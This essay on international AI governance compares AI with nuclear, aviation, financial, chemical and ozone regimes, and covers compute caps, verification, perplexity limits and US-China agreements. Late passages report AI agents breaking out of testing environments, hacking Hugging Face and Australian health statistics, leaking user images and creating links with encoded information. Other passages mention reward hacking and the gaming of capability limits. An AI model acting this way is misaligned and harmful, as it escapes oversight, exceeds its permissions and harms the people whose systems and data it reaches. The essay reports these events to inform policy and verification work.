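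Critics first questioned whether a nuclear-style agency for AI would have anything to inspect. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and leave traces. Afina and Lewis argue that AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, so an agency could not contain it in the same way, particularly once developers publish their models. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that such an agency was unlikely, for a similar reason.

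Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks an AI agency could track computer chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he argues that the supply of advanced chips is easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. An agency could use this concentration to find the largest data centres.

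Monitoring chips, as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium, would work well for frontier AI models but poorly for less advanced ones. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, and far more companies could build one without attracting attention. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb doesn't fall over time. Chip inspections could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous AI capability, but they probably couldn't prevent it for decades, as nuclear safeguards have helped to do with nuclear weapons.

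Time is another difficulty. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could react, but Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or even seconds. He also doubts that inspectors could easily tell whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that states created nuclear controls after Hiroshima had led them to agree that the danger was real and shown them what form it took. In 2023, he saw no similar agreement about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Governments have more evidence now, including AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. But those incidents killed nobody, and Trump still calls the existential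 threat a hoax.

Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* also points to the dominance of private companies in AI. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because private companies own nuclear power plants in several countries and their governments still require them to admit IAEA inspectors. Protecting trade secrets would be harder in AI, because stolen model weights could be worth billions of dollars and fit on a portable drive.

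A bigger difference is which countries the inspectors would need to visit. The United States and the Soviet Union built the nuclear system to stop other countries from getting the weapons that they already had. The most dangerous AI models are in the United States and China, so an inspectorate that mainly visited other countries would miss almost all the models that matter. Washington and Beijing would have to open their own leading laboratories to inspectors, and each could veto any Security Council punishment against it.

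The IAEA is therefore a much better precedent for keeping frontier AI from spreading to new countries than for restraining the two leading countries. Arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison for restraining the leaders. Brundage still supports an IAEA for AI because nearly everyone wants to prevent AI from escaping control or helping terrorists make biological weapons. A trusted inspector could assure rivals that everyone was taking basic precautions, even if it could not settle a serious conflict between them.

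### Offering access in return for restraint

The nuclear bargain offered countries benefits in return for giving up nuclear weapons. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar incentive for AI. Governments and companies would form a partnership to develop advanced models or buy access to them for its members, and membership could depend on adopting safety rules.

An AI partnership has been compared with Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and with the IAEA's bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The bank can supply fuel to a country whose normal supplier has cut it off, which reduces that country's need to build its own enrichment plant. An AI partnership could similarly reassure Kenya that a foreign government would not suddenly cut off a model Kenyan hospitals relied on. The American export controls of June 2026 made the fear of such a cutoff more reasonable.

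However, power plant fuel needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a general-purpose model may be able to write a school lesson and look for a weakness in a power grid without further processing. The partnership could keep the weights on its own computers and provide only supervised access, but members would then depend on the partnership. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that access alone won't help much where people lack reliable electricity or training.

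This bargain is unlikely to attract the United States or China, since both already have advanced AI. It could attract countries that might otherwise host unregulated developers.

### What other regimes use instead of a bomb scare

Few international bodies began with a shock like Hiroshima. The table compares the main candidates with the conditions in AI.

| Body | Main function | Source of leverage | Fit with AI |
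|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency (IAEA) | Inspection and technical help | Access to technology; referral to the Security Council | Good for limiting spread, poor for restraining the leaders |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | Scientific consensus | The authority of its reports | Good, but slow and short of company data |
| Civil aviation body (ICAO) | Standards and audits of regulators | Access to foreign airspace | Promising if large markets join |
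| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | Inspection and destruction of weapons | Trade limits; political pressure | Good for inspecting companies, poor for military AI |
| Money-laundering task force (FATF) | Standards and peer review | Access to international finance | Good for smaller AI powers |
| CERN | Joint research | Shared costs and equipment | Better for safety research than for frontier models |
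| Montreal Protocol | Phase-out of harmful chemicals | Trade bans, funding and substitutes | Good for narrow limits, poor for capability caps |

### The climate panel

Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research. Its reports are meant to inform policy without telling governments which policy to choose. Government delegates approve the most important summaries line by line, but every change must be consistent with the scientists' full report. States accepted the panel because it did not commit them to anything and gave them some control over the wording.

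AI shares that condition, and the UN's new scientific panel on AI uses a similar approach without the line-by-line approval. But even a body with no power over governments can annoy them. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's experts, and in January 2026 it announced it was leaving the IPCC.

The scientific work is also harder for an AI panel than for the IPCC. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment using 14,000 papers, whereas research on advanced AI's risks was still limited in 2023. Maas and Villalobos report Huw Roberts's objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments. Climate scientists can also measure temperatures themselves, while AI researchers often need a company's permission to study its newest model. Each round of IPCC reports takes five to seven years. An AI panel on that schedule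 would describe models that were no longer in use, so short, frequent briefs make more sense.

### Aviation and the certification of regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has set standards for international flights since 1947. It audits whether governments supervise their airlines properly, but it can't ground an aircraft. Its standards matter because governments can close their airspace to airlines from countries with inadequate supervision. The United States and the EU both restrict such airlines, so if a government neglects safety, its national carrier may be unable to fly to New York or Paris.

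States accepted common aviation rules because international aviation can't function without them. Grossi said that governments can be "as sovereignist as you want" but still have to follow common rules if they want to fly. He thinks even administrations that distrust international organisations keep supporting bodies that have a clear task and provide an obvious service.

Robert Trager and others have proposed applying this method to AI. In their plan, as Maas and Villalobos summarise it, an international organisation would certify national regulators instead of inspecting companies itself. Member countries would restrict trade with any country that lacked a certificate, and with any country whose products contained AI from an uncertified one. The second restriction would stop a company from avoiding the rule by selling its model through a foreign partner.

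National regulators would do most of the checking, so fewer outsiders would see company secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor developers for them.

Suppose the organisation refused to certify the United States because the country had no federal regulator for frontier models. If the San Francisco company earned 20% of its $10 billion revenue in member countries, it would risk losing $2 billion a year, forty times the $50 million it might spend on meeting safety rules. The company would have a strong reason to ask Congress for a regulator, the opposite of what the industry usually lobbies for.

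The plan needs members that are willing to ban a good product. A country that bans an unsafe airline loses little, because other airlines can fly the same route, but one that banned American models would be left with older systems or with Chinese models, which are months behind. Washington could also retaliate with tariffs. Britain already worries that a much weaker rule could lose it access to American models. The plan would be more credible if the EU, Japan, India and several other large markets acted together, because they would be costly to lose and hard to punish all at once.

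A foreign regulator can exclude an aircraft by refusing it permission to land. But people can download open weights despite a sales ban, and trade limits don't affect models that developers use only internally.

### The money-laundering task force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a body without binding rules can get countries to change their laws. The G7 group of rich democracies created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It recommends measures such as making banks identify their customers, and teams from other countries assess how well each country applies them.

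The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses in their controls against money laundering and terrorist financing, and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks then become more careful about doing business in the listed countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Pakistan passed a series of laws to get off the grey list, and left it in 2022.

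Ho and colleagues note that many countries adopt the task force's standards without being full members because they think doing so serves their interests. An AI version could start quickly, since a few governments could agree on standards without a treaty. Its leverage might come from advanced chips and cloud computing, which a few countries control. A Gulf state that wanted to buy 100,000 chips might have to show that it protected model weights and required developers to report accidents.

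The United States holds much of that leverage, however, just as much of the task force's power comes from the importance of the dollar. It could use the leverage to improve rules in countries that buy its chips, but those countries could not use it to make the United States regulate American developers. China would probably see such a list as another American export control. The model is therefore best suited to preventing new safe havens for careless developers.

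### The chemical weapons inspectorate

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary factories as well as military sites, which makes the organisation a useful precedent for AI, a technology that private companies use for mostly peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members. By 2023, the inspectors had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

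States accepted such intrusive checks for several reasons. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had horrified the public. The Cold War had ended, and the major armies no longer thought they needed chemical weapons when they had nuclear bombs and precise conventional weapons. The chemical industry also helped design the inspections so that companies could protect their trade secrets. American manufacturers then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, partly because it required member countries to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out.

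AI companies might support inspections for the same reasons if they helped to design them and would lose customers without them. Armies are the problem, because the Pentagon is increasing its use of AI, whereas armies had largely lost interest in poison gas.

The convention's record is mixed even under those better conditions. Wasil describes how members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that it had violated the ban, while Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024, the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the organisation opened no official investigation.

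Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site with as little as 12 hours' notice, but none has ever done so. Governments may fear that rivals would demand inspections in return or that inspectors would find nothing. The length of notice would matter even more in AI, because a developer could copy a model elsewhere and delete the original within 12 hours, while a factory can't easily remove every trace of a nerve agent in that time. AI inspectors would therefore need records that a developer couldn't alter after receiving notice of a visit.

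### CERN and the joint laboratory

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. None could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone, and many European physicists were leaving for America. The research had no direct military or commercial use, and the founding convention requires the laboratory to publish its results. Governments could therefore share the work without giving a rival an obvious advantage.

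Wasil reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called a "CERN for AI" the best path for the last few years before artificial general intelligence. The British investor Ian Hogarth proposed an "island", a highly secure international laboratory where all research on superintelligence would take place. Because it would have no competitors, this laboratory could wait for safety research to catch up.

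AI lacks nearly all the conditions that made CERN possible. Companies can raise enough money for frontier models themselves and expect large profits, and armies want the results. CERN also did not need to stop anyone else from building an accelerator, whereas Hogarth's island would need a worldwide ban on similar research. Its members would therefore first have to solve the inspection problem that the joint laboratory was supposed to make less urgent. The laboratory would also give extraordinary power to whoever ran it.

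A laboratory limited to safety research would be much easier to create. Ho and colleagues propose one that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, but they warn that companies may refuse that access and that the project could take safety experts away from the developers that need them. They also mention ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, as a precedent. ITER is in some ways a better precedent than CERN because its members include the United States, China and Russia. But it is years late, and rivals share fusion research partly because commercial fusion power still seems distant. A joint AI project would have to start with work that gave no member a quick advantage, such as better ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its testers.

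### How the ozone treaty brought countries in

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, although it has no inspectorate like the IAEA's. The treaty phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons that companies once used in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Each country had a reason to leave the phase-out to others, because it would benefit from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it gave up the chemicals itself.

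Trade measures changed that calculation. Members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty and could also restrict products that contained them, so each new member made it more attractive for the next country to join. For example, if giving up CFCs costs a country $100 million a year, and staying out costs it $5 million a year for each member that restricts trade with it, the country saves money by staying out when fewer than 20 members restrict trade and loses money when more than 20 do.

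Substitutes for CFCs lowered the number of members needed to start this process. If a new chemical cuts the cost of giving up CFCs from $100 million to $25 million, staying out costs more than giving them up once the treaty has more than five members. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had been researching alternatives and came to support international limits, partly because it could sell the replacements. Developing countries got ten more years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China and India joined soon after governments agreed to create the fund.

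The negotiators also made sure that a few willing countries would not have to bear the cost alone. The protocol could take effect only after it had been joined by at least 11 countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the chemicals. A similar condition in an AI treaty, based on computing power, would reassure American and Chinese companies that their main rivals would also be bound. It would also let the United States block the treaty by staying out, since so much of the world's AI computing power is there.

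How easily governments could repeat this success depends on what an AI treaty requires developers to give up. If a treaty banned models that help people make biological weapons, developers would have something like a substitute. They could try to remove or block that knowledge and still sell a model that writes software, translates documents and answers medical questions. Moonshot gave up something real when it removed cyberattack material, but its model still led the open-weight rankings. If a narrow safeguard leaves a model that competitive, fairly mild trade measures could persuade countries to require it.

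A cap on general capability has no such substitute, because customers and armies want the next model to be more capable. Trade measures would have to be far harsher to make up for that loss, and the two countries that would lose most from the cap are among those best able to impose such measures.

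## Could an international limit on AI development be verified and enforced?

Trade measures can uphold a cap on AI capability only if other countries can tell when someone has broken it. Nobody can know before training exactly what a model will be able to do, so most draft treaties instead limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

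Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> operations. The campaign group PauseAI suggested 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 10,000 times as many. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites both figures in its review of such proposals and recommends its own treaty.

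### Two draft treaties

Scholefield and colleagues call their proposal a "conditional AI safety treaty" because it would let developers train large models as long as safety institutes were satisfied with them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt the development of more capable general models, possibly for decades.

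| Clause | Conditional treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | Safety institutes set and revise a threshold | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations; approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Larger models | Allowed under audit, with pauses if the risk is unacceptable | Forbidden |
| Research | No limits | Ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
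| Chips | Cloud companies identify their customers and report their use | More than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, only in monitored buildings |
| Who decides | National safety institutes | A council that starts with the United States and China |
| Breaches | Each member state enforces the rules | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

Suppose the imaginary San Francisco company plans a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Under the conditional treaty it could start, but a public safety institute would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, and private auditors would check the company's security and management. Under the MIRI draft, the run would be a hundred times over the limit. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used four to five times the compute it would allow. The draft would let people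 keep using existing models, and it makes exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

The conditional treaty has the advantage of responding to evidence about a particular model, but that evidence is often poor. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests can't certify a system as safe. The treaty is also unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive. It says institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so inconclusive tests would stop development. But it also says states must pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, so inconclusive tests would let development continue. Negotiators would have to choose between the two standards, and developers would push hard for the second.

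Another weakness of the conditional treaty is that it relies on trust. For security reasons, each institute may be able to examine only models developed in its own country. China and the United States would then each have to take the word of the other's institute that a model was safe. The MIRI draft supports independent checks by both governments, which rivals are more likely to believe. But under that draft, other countries would have to follow limits set by a council on which they initially had no seat.

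Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models, which almost no AI rule now in force does. Otherwise, a developer could move a forbidden project to an army laboratory. But covering military models would also make the treaty much harder for the Pentagon and the Chinese military to accept.

Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty would give up useful AI, end the United States' lead, expose some secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these drawbacks. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably disagree. Scher and colleagues also accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

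### How would other countries know?

Inspectors would have to find the chips and check how they were being used. Under the MIRI draft, they would also have to look for banned research.

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who bought chips, and where they should be | Sales and customs records exist; tracking devices need more research | A country's total computing power |
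| Satellite and electricity data | Where large data centres are | Usable now | Power supplies and locations |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether declared chips are really there | Practical, but no agency has the right to enter | Equipment and security arrangements |
| Workload checks | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Early research | Training methods, weights and customers' data |
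| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Usable now, but much riskier in some countries | Whatever the witness knows |
| Intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Already in use | The spying country's sources |

A chip register can be almost complete and still miss enough chips for a dangerous project. Suppose a country has ten million AI chips and declares 99% of them. If each of the hidden 100,000 performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, they could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about twelve days. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to search for existing chips as well as track new ones. Voluntary declarations wouldn't be enough, because each side would assume the other was hiding some.

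Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, then inspections, then devices built into the chips. The easier methods reveal less about what a data centre is doing. Customs records can show that a company has 50,000 chips, but not whether it is using them to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

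Workload checks are meant to tell those two activities apart. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do this with few inspector visits. Until then, its draft would give inspectors continuous physical access, which developers would be reluctant to allow. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback, is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of the training consists of running the model to produce attempts.

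Nuclear inspectors already combine many imperfect methods. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI equivalents, and discusses three of them in detail:

- **A database of public information: high feasibility.** The nuclear agency automatically collects news, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts, and analysts check the results. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company.
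- **Voluntary reports: medium feasibility.** Developers already publish some test results, and could add summaries of their computing use and records of accidents. They could also leave out anything embarrassing.
- **A full inventory of equipment: low feasibility.** Developers would give a central authority a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in each data centre.

Krawec gives the chip inventory a low rating because no authority can demand one. Counting chips isn't especially hard, so the rating would improve if a treaty created such an authority. The public database is easier to start, but a government hiding a project would try to keep it out of the news and scientific journals.

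Krawec's main lesson from the nuclear system is that inspectors should compare information from separate sources. If three methods each have a 50% chance of catching a secret project, and they fail independently, together they have an 87.5% chance. A moderate penalty could then be enough to deter cheating. But if all three rely on the same false declaration, the second and third add very little.

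A ban on research would be particularly hard to verify. Scher and colleagues think it is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a researcher in China would probably take a much greater risk by speaking to foreign inspectors than one in California would. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so interviews will reveal less, and inspectors would need to see records of what AI agents had done as well.

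### Why a fixed compute threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, assume that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Anson Ho and others, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that it falls about sixfold. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. The last column again assumes 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per chip per second.

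| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in one year | In two years | Time until 16 H100s could train it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 6 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Just under 4 years |

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring, and that many cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the faster rate, a small company could use them to train a model equivalent to today's frontier models before 2031. This may happen later, since some improvements work only on large clusters and progress could slow. It could also happen sooner, because AI is speeding up the research. A single invention can also greatly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven, according to research that Scher and colleagues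 cite.

Governments could keep lowering the threshold. Miotti and Wasil wanted treaty members to meet at least once a year to review it, and other researchers have suggested revising it every couple of months. But each reduction would subject more people to the rules. If the limit had to fall sixfold a year, it would drop from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> in five years, which 16 H100s could reach in nine days. Inspectors would then have to monitor universities and small businesses, and eventually perhaps home computers.

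Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting only chips would let AI improve through better algorithms. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this. Their argument is sound if the aim is to stop progress for decades. A treaty meant to delay it by two or three years could use a falling threshold instead, without restricting what scientists study.

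Compute thresholds already miss some of the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. California and South Korea both use 10<sup>26</sup> as the threshold for their frontier rules, so those rules may not cover these models.

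Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs for large developers. That would be a sensible change for now, and Anthropic expects it to affect its own models more than most rivals'. But if the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling sixfold a year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs today would fall below the new threshold in about 15 months.

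In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring chips, and wondered whether unmonitored computers might already be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones could have used more compute. Training with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days would still take about 13,000 H100s, which are much easier to find than sixteen. Anthropic's figures are a good reason to lower the thresholds soon, but they don't show that monitoring chips has become useless.

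### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A limit based on what models can do wouldn't become outdated in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

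Jakub Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross it only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

In a post on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea and proposed that limits should loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did report that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after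 an agent escaped from a testing environment. The pause makes their proposal more credible, but it cannot replace a rule that applies to every company.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. If a developer learns to reach the same score with a sixth of the operations, a limit on perplexity still applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a member of METR who thinks it is a better guide than compute alone.

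Companies' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text differently into tokens, which can be words or parts of words. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides the sentence into ten tokens, its loss is 2 per token and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other uses twenty tokens, its loss is 1 per token and its perplexity is 2.7. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. An auditor could solve most of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character.

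Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own scores, but raised more serious objections. Perplexity does not reflect much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress.

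A limit could also change how companies train their models. If they can't improve pretraining, they have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat on its tasks when the reward is badly designed. They could also develop better training methods while the limit is in place and use them all as soon as it rises.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies could manipulate the score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model trained never to write the letter Z. The model would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could examine the training data and code.

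Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step. They expect auditors to catch the worst manipulation, and think the developers could later add limits on reinforcement learning and new algorithms. The proposal is reasonable for a few American companies that already let outsiders test their models. Perplexity has a bigger disadvantage between rival states, because inspectors can't measure it for a model they don't know exists, whereas they can estimate compute by finding and counting chips. A treaty would therefore still need to monitor chips.

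Others would limit how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to making models more capable. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. That forecast is very uncertain, but the disclosures would be useful even without a cap.

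Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes similar figures on the company's compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. If this works, governments could learn from it how to check a developer's claims without publishing the developer's secrets.

### What would happen to a country that cheated?

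Once inspectors had found a violation, other countries would need a way to stop it. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states and rely mainly on incentives, particularly trade and shared access to AI. They cite research finding that treaties on trade or finance have worked better than others. But shared access would give the United States and China little reason to comply.

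Enforcement under the MIRI draft would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and travel bans. Members would also refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. This could work well against most countries, since few can make advanced chips. It would be less effective against the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. China is building its own chip industry, partly because of American export controls, and it can retaliate by restricting supplies of rare earth metals. Either country could also veto UN sanctions.

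A country denied new chips can still use the ones it has. With 100,000 undeclared chips, a cheating state might finish a forbidden model in twelve days, long before sanctions had much effect. Scher and colleagues considered whether a treaty should require decommissioning existing AI chips and their supply chain, which might force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using AI, which makes the treaty easier to accept but leaves less time to react to a violation.

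If sanctions failed, MIRI's draft would allow members to disrupt a project by other means. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a system of deterrence on a similar threat. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state trying to gain a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first through spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation that discouraged the superpowers from attacking each other.

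This idea is attractive because it doesn't require a treaty or much trust. States already spy on each other and sometimes sabotage dangerous projects, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could plausibly say they were describing a danger that any government racing ahead would face anyway. They recommended that governments make clear which actions would provoke a response, and build large data centres away from cities to protect civilians.

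Critics, including analysts at RAND, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim retaliates afterwards. With AI, a state would have to strike before its rival succeeded, without knowing exactly how close the rival was. The two sides might also disagree about when ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on suspicion risks attacking a data centre that was only serving customers.

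Sabotage also tends to delay a project instead of ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium. An AI developer could recover faster if it had copies of its model elsewhere. A state that expected sabotage might hide its computers underground or spread them across many sites, which would make later inspection harder.

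The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. A leader convinced that a rival was about to build a superintelligence might accept that risk, but a threat to attack would not be credible for most violations. Inspections would make a crisis less likely, because a government that could check what a rival's chips were doing would have less reason to attack them on suspicion.

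## What can the United States and China agree on while they compete?

The United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI, tell each other about serious accidents and keep people involved in some military decisions. They were probably able to agree on these steps because none of them would stop a training run on either side. Neither government has offered to go much further and let the other's inspectors see how its chips are being used.

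### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans sent technology specialists, while the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

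The leaders did better in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended arms control talks with the United States four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so any joint statement about nuclear weapons was an achievement. But neither government had to concede much, because the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement also does not cover the systems that inform the decision. If an AI system misreads radar data and produces a false warning that missiles will land in ten minutes, a president would still make the choice, but on false information.

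### A summer of accidents

The two governments reached their next agreement on AI in September 2026, and by then they had real accidents to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face. The agents also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and reportedly created nearly a million links containing encoded information, according to a headline in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

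The intrusion into Australia's health statistics happened even earlier, in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise at OpenAI. The company found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Australian public learned of the intrusion about three months later.

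Calls for a slowdown grew in September, including from the heads of the leading American developers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the deal followed weeks of pressure for stricter regulation, but this does not show that the pressure caused it. A Nikkei report from before the talks, summarised in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), offers a somewhat closer link. According to the report, the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This agenda fits the summer's events, although worries about hacking were already strong in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

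### One deal, two texts

On 20 September, at talks in Manhattan with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He described this as a channel for communication, not a treaty. Stanciuc noted that the Chinese readout mentioned AI but not the proposal. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed.

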